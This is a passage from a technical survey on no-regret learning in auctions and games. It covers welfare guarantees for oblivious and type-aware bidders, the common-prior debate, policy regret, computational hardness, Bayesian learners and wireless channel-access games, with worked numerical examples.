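In the two-market example, suppose the type-aware agent chooses at random when both markets are open. To decide about the first market, the oblivious agent assumes it is open and simulates whether the other is. Half the time the simulated market is closed, and the agent places the order. Otherwise it places the order with probability 1/2. It therefore orders in the first market with probability 3/4, and it decides separately about the second market in the same way. Since each market is open half the time, an order goes through in each with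 probability 3/8, the same as for the type-aware agent.

The average payment is therefore the same, $0.75p$, but the purchases are now independent, so the agent gets at least one unit with probability $1-(5/8)^2 \approx 0.61$ instead of 0.75. At a price of 0.4, this deviation earns 0.31. Always ordering in both markets earns more, 0.35, but the proof only needs a deviation that is good enough.

In general, a bidder that switches from the type-aware to the oblivious deviation wins in each market just as often and pays the same on average. The switch changes only the coordination between its purchases, which lowers its expected value by at most a factor of $\gamma$.

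This isn't quite enough, because the bidder's payments don't shrink with its value. At a price of 0.85, the type-aware agent earns 0.11, while the oblivious deviation yields 0.61 in value but costs 0.64, a loss. Hoefer and colleagues solve this by having the bidder act as if everything were worth $1/\gamma$ of its true value. With two markets, the agent then treats the unit as worth 0.75 and doesn't order at 0.85.

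Let $b_i'$ be the oblivious deviation and $b_i^{A_i}$ the type-aware one, both designed for the reduced valuation $v_i/\gamma$. Write $v_i(\cdot)$ and $p_i(\cdot)$ for the bidder's value and payment when it uses a deviation against the others' bids. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[v_i(b_i')]-\mathbb{E}[p_i(b_i')]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{v_i(b_i^{A_i})}{\gamma}\Big]-\mathbb{E}[p_i(b_i^{A_i})].$$

The right side is the payoff of a type-aware bidder whose valuation is $v_i/\gamma$. Summing over bidders and applying the known smoothness result to these reduced valuations gives a lower bound of $(\lambda/\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{OPT}]-\mu\,\mathbb{E}[R]$, where $R$ is the revenue. The rest of the argument is the same as for type-aware bidders.

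As before, the draws exist only in the proof, so the bidders don't need to know how often markets open.

### What the bound guarantees in first-price auctions

In first-price auctions with submodular valuations, the correlation gap lowers the welfare guarantee from 63% for type-aware bidders to $(1-1/e)^2$, or 40%, for oblivious ones. The loss is smaller with few markets. The guarantee for oblivious bidders is 47% with two markets and 44% with three.

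*Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues, 2013) proves that 63% is the best possible guarantee for submodular valuations when bidders can bid on every item, even in Nash equilibria. The worst case in this setting is therefore the same for Nash equilibria, Bayes-Nash equilibria and CCEs, so dropping the Bayes-Nash assumption does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee for oblivious bidders cannot exceed 63% either, because ignoring availability makes no difference when every market is always open. Hoefer and colleagues give no example in which oblivious bidders with submodular valuations do as badly as 40%, so the true worst case is somewhere between 40% and 63%.

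The guarantee also holds when some bidders are oblivious and others are type-aware. Rivals can respond to their own availability without affecting the proof, because access is independent and their availability therefore gives no information about which markets are open to the deviating bidder. The bound is better in mixed markets because only the oblivious bidders' valuations need to be reduced. For example, if type-aware bidders would receive half the value in the best allocation, the guarantee is $0.63\times(0.5+0.5\times0.63)$, or about 52%.

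The oblivious deviation makes learning harder in one respect. A type-aware bidder that wants one item from twenty markets must avoid regret against just 21 plans, because its deviation bids in at most one market. The oblivious deviation may bid in several. If it makes either a fixed bid or no bid in each market, it mixes over $2^{20}$ plans, or about a million. With full feedback and payoffs between 0 and 1, exponential weights would need about 22,000 rounds to reach a regret of 0.05, rather than 4,900. It would need more rounds if overbuying could cause large losses. But a type-aware learner would need its 4,900 rounds for each of about a million availability sets, so the oblivious learner still learns far faster.

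### Markets open to everybody or nobody

Bidders often lose access to a market together, such as when a seller runs out of stock or a platform goes offline. Hoefer and colleagues call this "everybody-or-nobody" admission, and they still assume that different markets open independently. Their welfare guarantee for first-price auctions with submodular valuations then falls to $(1-1/e)^3/4$, or about 6%.

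This drop comes mostly from mixing the two kinds of bidder. If all bidders are type-aware, each can infer the others' availability from its own. For each set of open markets, they then play an ordinary game with known valuations, so the 63% guarantee still holds.

If all bidders are oblivious, the earlier proof also works with a small change. A bidder imagines one set of open markets for everybody, conditional on market $j$ being open. Its rivals' bids don't depend on availability, so for any fixed rival bids, its results in different markets are still independent. It wins each market as often as the type-aware deviation would, and the correlation gap again limits the loss, so the guarantee stays at 40%. Hoefer and colleagues don't state this case separately because their theorem also covers rivals that respond to availability.

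Type-aware rivals break this independence. One might bid high in market A whenever market B is closed, and stay out of both when both are open. The oblivious bidder's results in A then depend on whether B is open, so it may win both markets or neither, and the correlation gap no longer limits the loss.

The proof for this case avoids bundles and gives each item a substitute value within its own market. Each bidder makes two random draws, market by market, based on how the best allocation assigns each item when its market is open:

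- The background draw includes each item as often as its market is open. It stands for items that the bidders already have.
- The target draw includes each item with probability $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at least 1. It says which bidder should try to win the item.

If the target draw assigns an item to a bidder, the substitute value is what the item would add to that bidder's background items from earlier markets; otherwise it is zero. The bidder then treats the substitute values as everyone's real values in that market and makes the bid specified by the market's smoothness property. All bidders draw from the same distribution, so their total expected payoff is the same as if they had shared one draw, and smoothness applies to each market separately.

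Substitute values can be too high, because the bidder may win other items that make this one less useful. Diminishing returns limit the error, and it shrinks if bidders pursue fewer items, but then they also gain less. After both effects, the deviations secure a share of

$$\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha+1)}$$

of the background items' value, before subtracting revenue. By the correlation gap, the background items are worth at least 63% of the best welfare. Hoefer and colleagues choose $\alpha=2/\lambda$, about 3.2 here, and round the expression down to $\lambda^2/4$, or about 0.10. Multiplying by 0.63 gives the 6%.

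So $\lambda$ enters the bound twice, because bidders reduce their targets in proportion to it and then capture only a share $\lambda$ of what they pursue. The choice of $\alpha$ also makes the bound looser than necessary. With $\alpha\approx1.54$, the same expression is 0.155, which raises the guarantee to almost 10%.

| Which bidders respond to availability? | Independent access | Open to everybody or nobody |
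|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 63% |
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Some | 40% | 6% (10% with a better $\alpha$) |

The 6% is only the worst-case guarantee that this proof establishes. It would be surprising if adding better-informed bidders made a market six times worse.

A simple case shows how far typical outcomes may be from the bound. Two bidders each want one of two items, and either item is worth 1 to either bidder. Each market is independently open to both bidders half the time. The best average welfare is 1. If somebody wins the item in every open market, the worst outcome is that one bidder wins everything. Average welfare is then 0.75, because the second item is wasted whenever both markets are open.

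### Goods that pay off in matching groups

The same 63% guarantee holds for the wider class of XOS valuations when bidders are type-aware, but not when they are oblivious. Hoefer and colleagues prove that it fails for oblivious bidders even with a single buyer, so the failure does not depend on competition.

There are $k$ groups of $k$ items, and each item's market is open with probability $1/k$. The buyer can use items from only one group, so a collection is worth 2 for each item in its best-represented group. For example, the items could be spare parts for $k$ machines, only one of which the buyer will run. Bids can be 0, 1 or 2, and a bid of 0 wins nothing, so the buyer pays 1 for every item it gets.

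This valuation doesn't have diminishing returns. If the buyer has two parts for machine A and one for machine B, another part for B adds nothing, but the next one adds 2. Agrawal and colleagues use the same structure to show that the correlation gap can grow without limit. But a large gap doesn't by itself prove that oblivious bidders do badly, because a different proof might establish a good guarantee for them.

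With $k=4$ there are 16 items, each available a quarter of the time. A type-aware buyer picks the group with the most open markets and bids 1 on its items. The number of open markets in a group is binomial with mean 1, and the largest of the four counts averages 1.90. On average, the buyer gets a value of 3.79 and pays 1.90.

An oblivious buyer must choose its bids before it knows which group will do best. It should bid on all of a group or none of it, because each additional item in a group is more likely to be useful than the last.

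| Groups it bids on | Average value | Average payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.79 | 4 | −0.21 |

Its best choice is a single group, which gives a value of 2, or 53% of the type-aware buyer's 3.79. If it bid on everything, it would also get 3.79, but it would pay for many items it couldn't use.

As $k$ grows, the best group gets further ahead of the average one, so the type-aware buyer's value grows without limit, in proportion to $\log k/\log\log k$. Hoefer and colleagues show that the oblivious buyer's value stays below 17. It levels off at about 3.05 because bidding on more than two groups is never worth the cost.

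| $k$ | Items | Type-aware value | Oblivious value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.79 | 2.00 | 53% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.22 | 3.00 | 58% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8.39 | 3.04 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 13.3 | 3.05 | 23% |

The share eventually goes to zero, so no fixed guarantee is possible, but it falls extremely slowly. Each of these auctions has $\lambda=1/2$, which would guarantee 32% to oblivious bidders with submodular valuations. In this example, the share drops below 32% only with roughly 90,000 items. For markets of ordinary size, the example is stronger evidence that the proof doesn't extend to XOS valuations than that oblivious buyers would do terribly.

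### Types that call for different actions

Ignoring availability does less harm than ignoring most other kinds of type. An agent pays nothing for a bid in a closed market, so bidding in a few markets is a reasonable plan for most of the sets of open markets it might face. With other kinds of type, the right action for one type can be useless for another.

Suppose a delivery company has one van, and each day's only customer is in one of $K$ equally likely districts. The company earns 1 if it sends the van to the right district and 0 otherwise. A type-aware dispatcher, who knows the customer's district, earns 1 every day. An oblivious dispatcher earns $1/K$ on average wherever it sends the van. The oblivious dispatcher's regret goes to zero, although it earns only 10% of what is possible with ten districts and 1% with a hundred. An analyst could not detect this loss from regret, which compares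 the dispatcher only with fixed choices of district, and those also earn $1/K$ on average.

An analyst can detect such a loss only by comparing the agent with rules that respond to its type. In *Contextual Games*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) make this comparison using regret against the best fixed strategy, which they call contextual regret. They tested its value in a simulation of the Sioux Falls road network, where 528 agents each chose among five routes in every round. Road capacities changed at random, and before choosing, the agents could see the capacities of the roads they might use.

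Agents that used this information had shorter travel times and caused less congestion than agents running a similar algorithm that ignored it. A third algorithm took capacities into account but not the fact that similar traffic produces similar delays, and it also did worse than the full method, which used both. The experiment covers one network with five runs per method. After each round, agents using the full method also learned how busy their possible roads had been, which real drivers often don't know.

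### Values that change from round to round

Hoefer and colleagues partly extend their result to bidders whose values change. They consider a bidder who wants only one item and whose value for each item is drawn independently from a short list of $K$ possible values. The bidder treats each item as $K$ copies, one for each value on the list. A copy is available in a round if the item is worth at least the copy's value in that round.

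For example, suppose an item is worth 0.8 a quarter of the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The bidder splits it into a copy worth 0.8, available a quarter of the time, and a copy worth 0.4, available half the time. Their availability isn't independent, because the 0.4 copy is always available when the 0.8 copy is. But only the best available copy matters to a bidder that wants one item. If the 0.8 copy were available with probability 1/4 and the 0.4 copy independently with probability 1/3, the best copy would still be worth 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.4 a quarter of the time. The proof for independent availability then applies with the same correlation gap, so the guarantee for first-price auctions is again 40%.

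This bidder isn't completely oblivious, though. A bid in a closed market has no effect, but an item that is worthless to the bidder today is still for sale, and a bid on it may win and cost money. A simple filter therefore has to withhold the bid on a copy when the item's value is too low. The learner chooses instructions such as "bid 0.3 on this item if it is worth at least 0.8", and the filter applies them. The dispatcher in the delivery example has no such filter, so the extension doesn't contradict that example.

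The bidder still has much less to learn, because each instruction depends on the value of only one item. With twenty items and three possible values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of values but only 60 copies. This reduction relies on values being independent across items. If a busy season makes all the items more valuable, the copies of different items become available together, and the proof no longer applies. Hoefer and colleagues leave that case open.

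## Which Bayes-Nash assumptions disappear and which come back

No-regret learners need no beliefs about one another, so the model of the agents does not need a common prior. Most theorems about these learners still assume that types are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The other Bayes-Nash assumptions also return in weaker forms. Regret is calculated as if rivals would not have reacted to a different action, learning across many markets can be computationally hard, and a market whose participants keep changing requires a stricter kind of regret.

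### The common prior

Harsanyi's common prior has had several critics. Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theorists too often treat one trader's probability estimates about another as common knowledge, and he thought the field would progress by assuming less common knowledge. Stephen Morris asked in 1995 why economists let people's tastes differ without explanation but not their prior beliefs, since rationality doesn't require people to share either. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that in most applications the players always had their private information, so it is unclear what a prior from before they had it would describe.

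In 1987, Robert Aumann defended the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different beliefs. Any disagreement must then come from a difference in information, so a common prior lets an analyst study the effects of information alone. Aumann also proved that players who share a prior and always best-respond to what they know play a correlated equilibrium. Learners whose swap regret vanishes reach the set of correlated equilibria without holding any beliefs, so in repeated play an analyst can get the same result without deciding whether a common prior is justified.

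Another objection, a practical one from Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, is that a market's designer is unlikely to know the distribution, and even a designer who does can't count on the participants knowing it too.

### The distribution that remains

A no-regret bidder avoids this problem because it needs only its own payoffs. In a single first-price auction, the analyst doesn't need a distribution of values either. Suppose each bidder runs a separate learner for each of its possible values. Each bidder's deviation depends only on its own value, so summing the smoothness inequality over the rounds gives at least 63% of the best possible welfare, minus the regret, for any sequence of values. With ten values, ten bids and full feedback, exponential weights reduces a bidder's average regret to 0.05 within about 37,000 rounds, again for any sequence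 of values.

This simple argument doesn't extend to settings with several markets. There, the proof for type-aware bidders assumes independence between bidders, and even the convergence result for oblivious bidders assumes that availability can't be predicted from earlier rounds.

| Result for first-price auctions | Fixed distribution, fresh draws? | Independent between bidders? | Independent between markets? |
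|---|---|---|---|
| One market, type-aware bidders: 63% | No | No | Not applicable |
| Many markets, type-aware bidders: 63% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oblivious play approaches its equilibrium set | Yes | No | No |
| Many markets, some or all bidders oblivious: 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Markets open to everybody or nobody, mixed bidders: 6% | Yes | No | Yes |

Values that are independent in every round can look correlated in the pooled record if their distributions change over time. Suppose two bidders' values are independent in every round, but each is high with probability 0.9 in the busy half of the year and 0.1 in the quiet half. Over the whole year, each value is high half the time, so independence would make both high in 25% of rounds, but both are high in 41%. The proof for many markets therefore no longer applies to the pooled record.

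An analyst can test some of these assumptions. A platform that logs availability can check whether availability is correlated between bidders or from one round to the next, but it can't observe what bidders believe about one another.

### Regret when rivals react

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response only if the others follow theirs. An agent can achieve no regret on its own by running a suitable algorithm. Hartline describes no regret as a lower bound on rationality, since an agent that best-responds also has no regret. But this relies on rivals whose behavior doesn't depend on the agent's earlier actions.

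Suppose two wireless devices share a channel, and each chooses low or high power in every round. If both use low power, each earns 3. If only one uses high power, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both use high power, each earns 1. The second device copies the first device's previous choice.

| First device always uses | Its payoff | Best fixed choice against the log | Regret | Best fixed choice, counting reactions | Policy regret |
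|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High power | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Low power | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The device that earns 1 has no regret, because every rival in its log used high power, and low power would have earned nothing against them. The device that earns 3 has a regret of 1 per round, because regret is calculated as if it could have switched to high power without any response from its rivals.

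Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to deal with this. Write $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the payoff in round $t$ after the agent has played $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Then

$$\text{Policy regret}_T=\frac1T\Big[\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

The benchmark now includes the rival's reactions to the fixed action. No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret vanishes against every rival. With ten actions, at least one has a probability of 1/10 or more of being the algorithm's first move. A rival could make the payoff in every later round 0 after that move and 1 after any other. The algorithm's expected policy regret would then stay at about 0.1 or more per round, although its ordinary regret would be zero because its later actions wouldn't affect its payoffs.

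The guarantee holds again if the rival remembers only a limited number of rounds. The agent can repeat each action for a block of rounds, so that most of the block reflects the rival's settled response, and treat the block's average payoff as one observation. If the agent sees only its own payoffs, its policy regret per round then shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds rather than four.

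*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low regret of one kind can force high regret of the other, as it does for the two devices. It also shows that the conflict disappears if both players run stable no-regret algorithms, whose behavior changes little when a few recent rounds change. Exponential weights and Exp3 are stable in this sense. But the benchmark changes only the agent's last $m$ actions, where $m$ must be much smaller than $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is far fewer than 100 actions, so the result doesn't cover a rival's gradual adjustment to a permanent change of behavior.

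This does not affect the welfare bounds, which need only low ordinary regret, but it weakens the case for assuming that ordinary regret will be low. Camara and colleagues note that an agent that minimises policy regret can easily have high ordinary regret. The assumption is therefore safer in an auction with thousands of bidders, where one bidder barely influences the rest, than in a market with two sellers who watch each other's prices.

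### Hard computation on both sides

Finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can be hard even with one item. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) cites a 2021 proof that approximating one in a first-price auction is PPAD-hard when bidders have different priors. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but most researchers believe no fast method can always find one.

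In *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, Cai and Papadimitriou (2014) study many second-price auctions held at once. They prove that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for most settings of its variables, a problem thought to be much harder than the problems in NP. This holds even if all bidders but one value a set of items at the sum of the items' separate values.

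They turn the formula into an auction. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and it is true if every clause is true. Each clause becomes an item. Each variable becomes a bidder whose type is "true" or "false" with equal probability, and who values an item at 1 if that type makes the item's clause true. One more bidder wants only one item, no matter which, and values it at about 7/4.

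The additional bidder has two sensible plans. It can bid high on one item and always win it, paying about 1 whenever that item's clause is true. The clause is true with probability 7/8, so the bidder expects to earn about 7/4 − 7/8, or 7/8. Or it can bid low on every item and win one for free whenever some clause is false. This earns 7/4 times the probability that the formula is false, so the low bids are better if the formula is false for more than half of the variable settings. Even checking whether a given bid is a best response requires knowing whether that is the case, and 40 variables have about a trillion settings.

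A bidder that sampled a few thousand settings would do almost as well, because the two plans earn nearly the same when the count is close to half. Cai and Papadimitriou therefore prove separately that approximate equilibria are NP-hard to find for some error between 0.00007% and 0.07% of the best-response payoff. This result doesn't rule out a fast method with an error of 1%.

Cai and Papadimitriou show that finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is also NP-hard when types change every round, so no-regret learning doesn't avoid this computational difficulty. In their construction, the bidder already knows how everyone else behaves and still can't work out a good bid, so experience doesn't help.

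Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) prove a similar result for fixed types in *Learning in Auctions*. Suppose a bidder wants only one item and values all items equally, and on each past day every item was either cheap or far too expensive. To win something every day at the lowest cost, the bidder needs the smallest set of items that includes a cheap one on each day. Finding that set is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. They show that an efficient learner with no regret against every combination of bids could solve such problems, so none exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. The result holds even if prices come from one fixed distribution.

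In their alternative, no-envy learning, the learner competes with the best fixed bundle bought at its average price instead of with the best fixed bids. For example, suppose two items' prices alternate daily between 0.1 and 0.9, with one cheap whenever the other is expensive, and a bidder wants only one item and values either at 1. Bidding 0.5 on both wins the cheap item every day and earns 0.9. The best fixed bundle is one item at an average price of 0.5, which earns only 0.5, so no-envy is a much easier target here. If bidders have XOS valuations and don't overbid, no-envy learning still guarantees 50% of the best welfare in simultaneous second-price auctions. The algorithm is computationally efficient if the bidder can quickly find its favourite bundle at any prices.

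Hoefer and colleagues reply that bidders can still learn efficiently, because the welfare bounds only require them to have no regret against the comparison bids used in the proof. This is convincing for the type-aware bidder with 21 plans for twenty markets, but less clear for an oblivious bidder, whose comparison bids combine a separate choice in every market. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis's hardness result already applies when the bidder is compared against every way of placing either a fixed bid or no bid in each market. The welfare proof uses only one mixture of such bids, so an efficient method may exist, but the bidder can't calculate that mixture without knowing the distribution.

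### When participants come and go

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium describes a market whose rules and distribution of types stay the same. Ordinary regret is also a poor guide when conditions change. Suppose a buyer chooses between two suppliers every day for 2,000 days. Supplier A offers a payoff of 0.9 a day for the first 1,000 days and 0.1 afterwards, and supplier B does the reverse. Always choosing the same supplier averages 0.5 a day, so a buyer that averages 0.5 has no regret, even though switching from A to B after day 1,000 would have earned 0.9 a day.

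Exponential weights does this. It soon favours A and averages about 0.86 in the first half. After the change, A's total is so far ahead that the algorithm keeps choosing A almost until the end, and it averages about 0.14 in the second half. A buyer that switched away from A on day 1,001 would have earned 0.9 throughout.

Adaptive regret compares the learner's performance on every interval of rounds with that of the best fixed action for that interval. A learner with low adaptive regret would have to respond to the change, because A was a poor choice over the last 1,000 days. Most algorithms that achieve this modify an ordinary no-regret learner so that it relies less on the distant past.

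*Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses adaptive regret to extend the welfare bounds to changing populations. After every round, each player leaves with probability $p$, and an arbitrary new player takes its place. Players don't need beliefs about the newcomers, who don't have to come from any distribution. With 1,000 players and $p=0.001$, one player changes per round on average, so learners that restarted after every change wouldn't have time to learn. But each player stays for 1,000 rounds on average, which may be long enough.

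Their method requires three things:

1. The players have low adaptive regret.
2. The game in each round satisfies a slightly stronger form of smoothness.
3. There is a sequence of nearly optimal allocations in which each player's own part rarely changes.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose four bidders each want one item. The first would accept A or B, the second B or C, the third C or D, and the fourth only D. They get A, B, C and D respectively. Now the fourth leaves and is replaced by a bidder who wants only A. To satisfy everybody, the first three must switch to B, C and D. Leaving them where they are satisfies only three of the four bidders, but nobody has to learn a new target. Frequent switches raise the regret bound because a learner needs time to adjust. With ten actions, the exponential-weights bound is about 0.03 per round for a target that lasts 10,000 rounds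 and 0.3 for one that lasts 100.

Lykouris and colleagues therefore use a greedy allocation that responds only locally to each change and achieves at least about half the best welfare. For first-price auctions, *Learning in Games* (2016) gives a price of anarchy of about 3.16 with this allocation, twice the usual 1.58, so the guaranteed share of the best welfare falls from 63% to 32%. It also shows that the same guarantee holds at a higher turnover rate.

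In large markets with many copies of each good, the loss can be much smaller. Lykouris and colleagues use differentially private algorithms, which limit how much any one person's data can affect the output and so keep each player's allocation stable when another player is replaced. They guarantee close to 50% of the best possible welfare in first-price auctions (a price of anarchy near 2), even when some players are replaced every round. The share replaced each round has to shrink only slowly as the market grows.

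This differs from the stability that oblivious bidders need. Lykouris and colleagues allow newcomers of any type but limit how many arrive. Hoefer and colleagues let every bidder's availability change in every round, provided it follows fixed probabilities. Neither result covers a market where all the participants change at once unpredictably.

### Designing rules for a learning agent

The results so far take the market's rules as given. Designing the rules without a common prior is a different problem, because the best rules usually depend on what the participants believe.

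Camara and colleagues illustrate this with a drug company that designs clinical trials and a regulator that approves or rejects each drug. The company wants every drug approved, and the regulator wants to approve only good ones. Suppose both know that a third of drugs are good. Without a trial, the regulator rejects everything. With a fully accurate trial, it approves a third of drugs. The company does best with a trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. Half of the recommended drugs are then good, so the regulator might as well approve them, and two-thirds of all drugs are approved. This design relies on both sides knowing that a third of drugs are good.

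In the repeated version, drugs arrive in an arbitrary sequence and both sides learn each drug's quality afterwards. The company forecasts quality from past drugs and uses the forecast in place of the prior. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that among drugs given a 30% chance of being good, about 30% are. The company picks a trial that works even if the regulator's response is only approximately optimal. The company's trials depend on the quality of past drugs but not on the regulator's past decisions, so the regulator can't influence later trials, and the regulator's ordinary regret equals its policy regret.

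Low regret is still too weak an assumption if the regulator has private information, because the regulator could beat every fixed rule while using that information carelessly, and could use it only when the company chose certain trials. Camara and colleagues therefore assume low counterfactual internal regret, which holds the regulator to a benchmark that includes any information its behavior would have revealed under other mechanisms. An outsider would find this assumption difficult to check, since the record contains only the mechanism the company used.

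The forecasts can also take a very long time to become accurate. The bound for uninformed agents has one error term proportional to $n\,\delta^{1-n}/T^{1/4}$ and another proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, where $n$ is the number of possible states, $\delta$ is the spacing of a grid, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting both terms down to 0.1 takes about $10^{13}$ rounds with two states and nearly $10^{22}$ with three. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) gives a mechanism that removes this exponential dependence on the number of states. Both approaches concern one designer and one agent, so they don't replace the analysis of markets where many agents learn from one another.

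### Bayesian learners with different priors

Agents can also keep their beliefs and give up only the requirement that those beliefs be the same. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such agents can learn to play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and best-responds. The crucial condition, called a "grain of truth", is that no agent assigns zero probability to anything that can happen. Under this condition, the agents' forecasts of future play become accurate.

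John Nachbar later showed that agents often can't both predict well and best-respond after every possible history. Thomas Norman avoided much of this problem by requiring accuracy only along the actual path of play.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies these ideas to reasoning language models. Kang assumes that a model draws one hypothesis about its opponents' strategies from its current beliefs and best-responds to it, rather than assuming that the model maximises expected payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the model's expected payoff falls short of the maximum by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. With beliefs split 90% to 10% between two hypotheses, the shortfall is at most 0.18, and at 99% to 1% it is at most 0.02.

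The convergence result makes several assumptions:

- Each agent considers a finite menu of opponent strategies, which includes the true one.
- As play continues, the agent's beliefs concentrate on strategies that are equivalent to the true one for its own future payoffs.
- Each agent carries out the plan it has selected.
- At least one player could announce a fixed action in advance, let the others respond, and still get at least the lowest payoff to which they could otherwise hold it.

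The last condition excludes matching pennies, where a player who announces "heads" always loses but could win half the time by randomising. Under these assumptions, Kang proves that for any $\epsilon>0$, play eventually stays within $\epsilon$ of an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game, with probability one. Kang extends the result to agents that must learn their own average payoffs from noisy private observations, but those averages stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover types that change every round.

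The menu requirement is demanding because the opponent is also learning. Its true strategy is the complete rule by which it responds to every possible history, and the agent must have included that rule, or an equivalent one, in the menu before play began. The theorem also gives no number of rounds after which play is close to equilibrium. A no-regret learner needs no such menu and has an explicit bound.

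The two approaches can also predict different behavior. If both wireless devices start with low power and then copy each other's last choice, they use low power forever and earn 3 each. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if next round's payoff matters at least a third as much as the current one, so Bayesian learners could settle on them. No-regret learners couldn't, because each device would have a regret of 1 in every round.

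## Shared networks: channels, routes and queues

Wireless links that share channels can achieve a constant fraction of the best possible number of successful transmissions even if they ignore which channels are open. This result depends on each round being a fresh copy of the same game. In a packet queue, unserved packets carry over to the next round, so no-regret learners may need twice the capacity that a central scheduler would.

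### Transmit or wait

A link is a sender and its intended receiver. In each round, every link either transmits at a fixed power $p$ or waits. A signal weakens with distance $d$ in proportion to $d^{-\alpha}$. If $T$ is the set of links that transmit, link $i$ succeeds when its signal is strong enough compared with interference and background noise $\nu$:

$$\frac{p\,d(s_i,r_i)^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j\in T\setminus\{i\}}p\,d(s_j,r_i)^{-\alpha}+\nu}\;\ge\;\beta.$$

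Here $d(s_j,r_i)$ is the distance from sender $j$ to receiver $i$, and $\beta$ is the threshold. A sender's payoff is 1 for a success, 0 for waiting and −1 for a failed attempt, because failure wastes energy.

For example, let $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, with no noise and every sender at distance 1 from its own receiver. A rival sender's signal from distance 2 arrives with an eighth of the wanted signal's strength. Four such rivals bring the ratio down to 2, the minimum for success, and a fifth makes the transmission fail. Each rival contributes a quarter of the interference the link can tolerate. This fraction, capped at 1, is the rival's affectance on the link, written $a_{j,i}$. A link succeeds whenever the affectances on it add up to less than 1.

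Hoefer and colleagues turn this game into a smooth mechanism that resembles an all-pay auction. A success is worth 2 to a link, and every transmission costs 1 whether or not it succeeds, so the payoffs are the same as before. Let $S$ be the largest set of links that can all succeed together. For the deviation, links in $S$ transmit and all others wait. A link in $S$ then earns at least $1-2\sum_j a_{j,i}$. If it succeeds it earns 1, and if it fails the affectances add up to at least 1, so the expression is −1 or less. Write $D_j$ for the total affectance of sender $j$ on the other links in $S$. Together, the deviations then earn at least

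$$|S|-2\sum_{j\in T}D_j\;\ge\;|S|-2C\,|T|.$$

The last step needs a limit $C$ on how much one sender can disturb the links in $S$. Ásgeirsson and Mitra supplied it in *On a game theoretic approach to capacity maximization in wireless networks* (2010). When all senders use the same power, $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of links, although the proof may have to drop a fixed share of $S$ first.

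Revenue is $|T|$ and the best possible value is $2|S|$, so the mechanism is $(1/2,2C)$-smooth. Hoefer and colleagues write $\lambda=1$ because they count the optimum in transmissions rather than in value. If $C$ is at least 1/2, no-regret links achieve at least $1/(4C)$ of the maximum number of successes.

Two links that always block each other have $C=1$, which guarantees one success every four rounds. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit, which is a Nash equilibrium, they average one success every two rounds. If they take turns, which is a coarse correlated equilibrium, they get one every round.

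### Several channels, without looking

The composition theorems for oblivious learners extend this to several channels. The price of anarchy stays constant if access is independent across links and channels, or if each channel is open to everybody or to nobody, but the constants are poor. For links that need only one success per round, with $C=1$, the guarantee is 25% with one permanently open channel. With many channels and independent access, it falls to about 10%, because the proof scales the value of a success down from 2 to about 1.26 while the penalty for transmitting stays at 1. With everybody-or-nobody access, it is about 2%.

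Typical losses may be far smaller. For example, suppose a single link has ten channels, each open a tenth of the time, and faces no interference. If the link can observe which channels are open, it transmits successfully in 65% of rounds, since all ten are closed in the other 35%. An oblivious link does best by attempting seven channels at once. It transmits successfully in 52% of rounds and earns 0.34 on average, compared with 0.1 from attempting a single channel.

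This requires a radio that can use several channels in the same round and a filter that blocks transmissions on closed channels. The device therefore needs to know which channels are open, even though its learning algorithm doesn't.

### Sleeping experts

*Sleeping Experts in Wireless Networks* (Dams, Hoefer and Kesselheim, 2013) gives an older method for devices with one radio. The links use licensed spectrum when its owners aren't using it. Before each round, a link looks up which channels are open, then transmits on one of them or waits. Afterwards it learns only whether its own attempt succeeded.

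In "sleeping experts" learning problems, some actions are unavailable in some rounds. Dams and colleagues compare each link's performance with that of the best fixed ranking of its options, which are the channels and waiting. Their measure, ordering regret, is essentially the ranking regret of Schwarz and colleagues.

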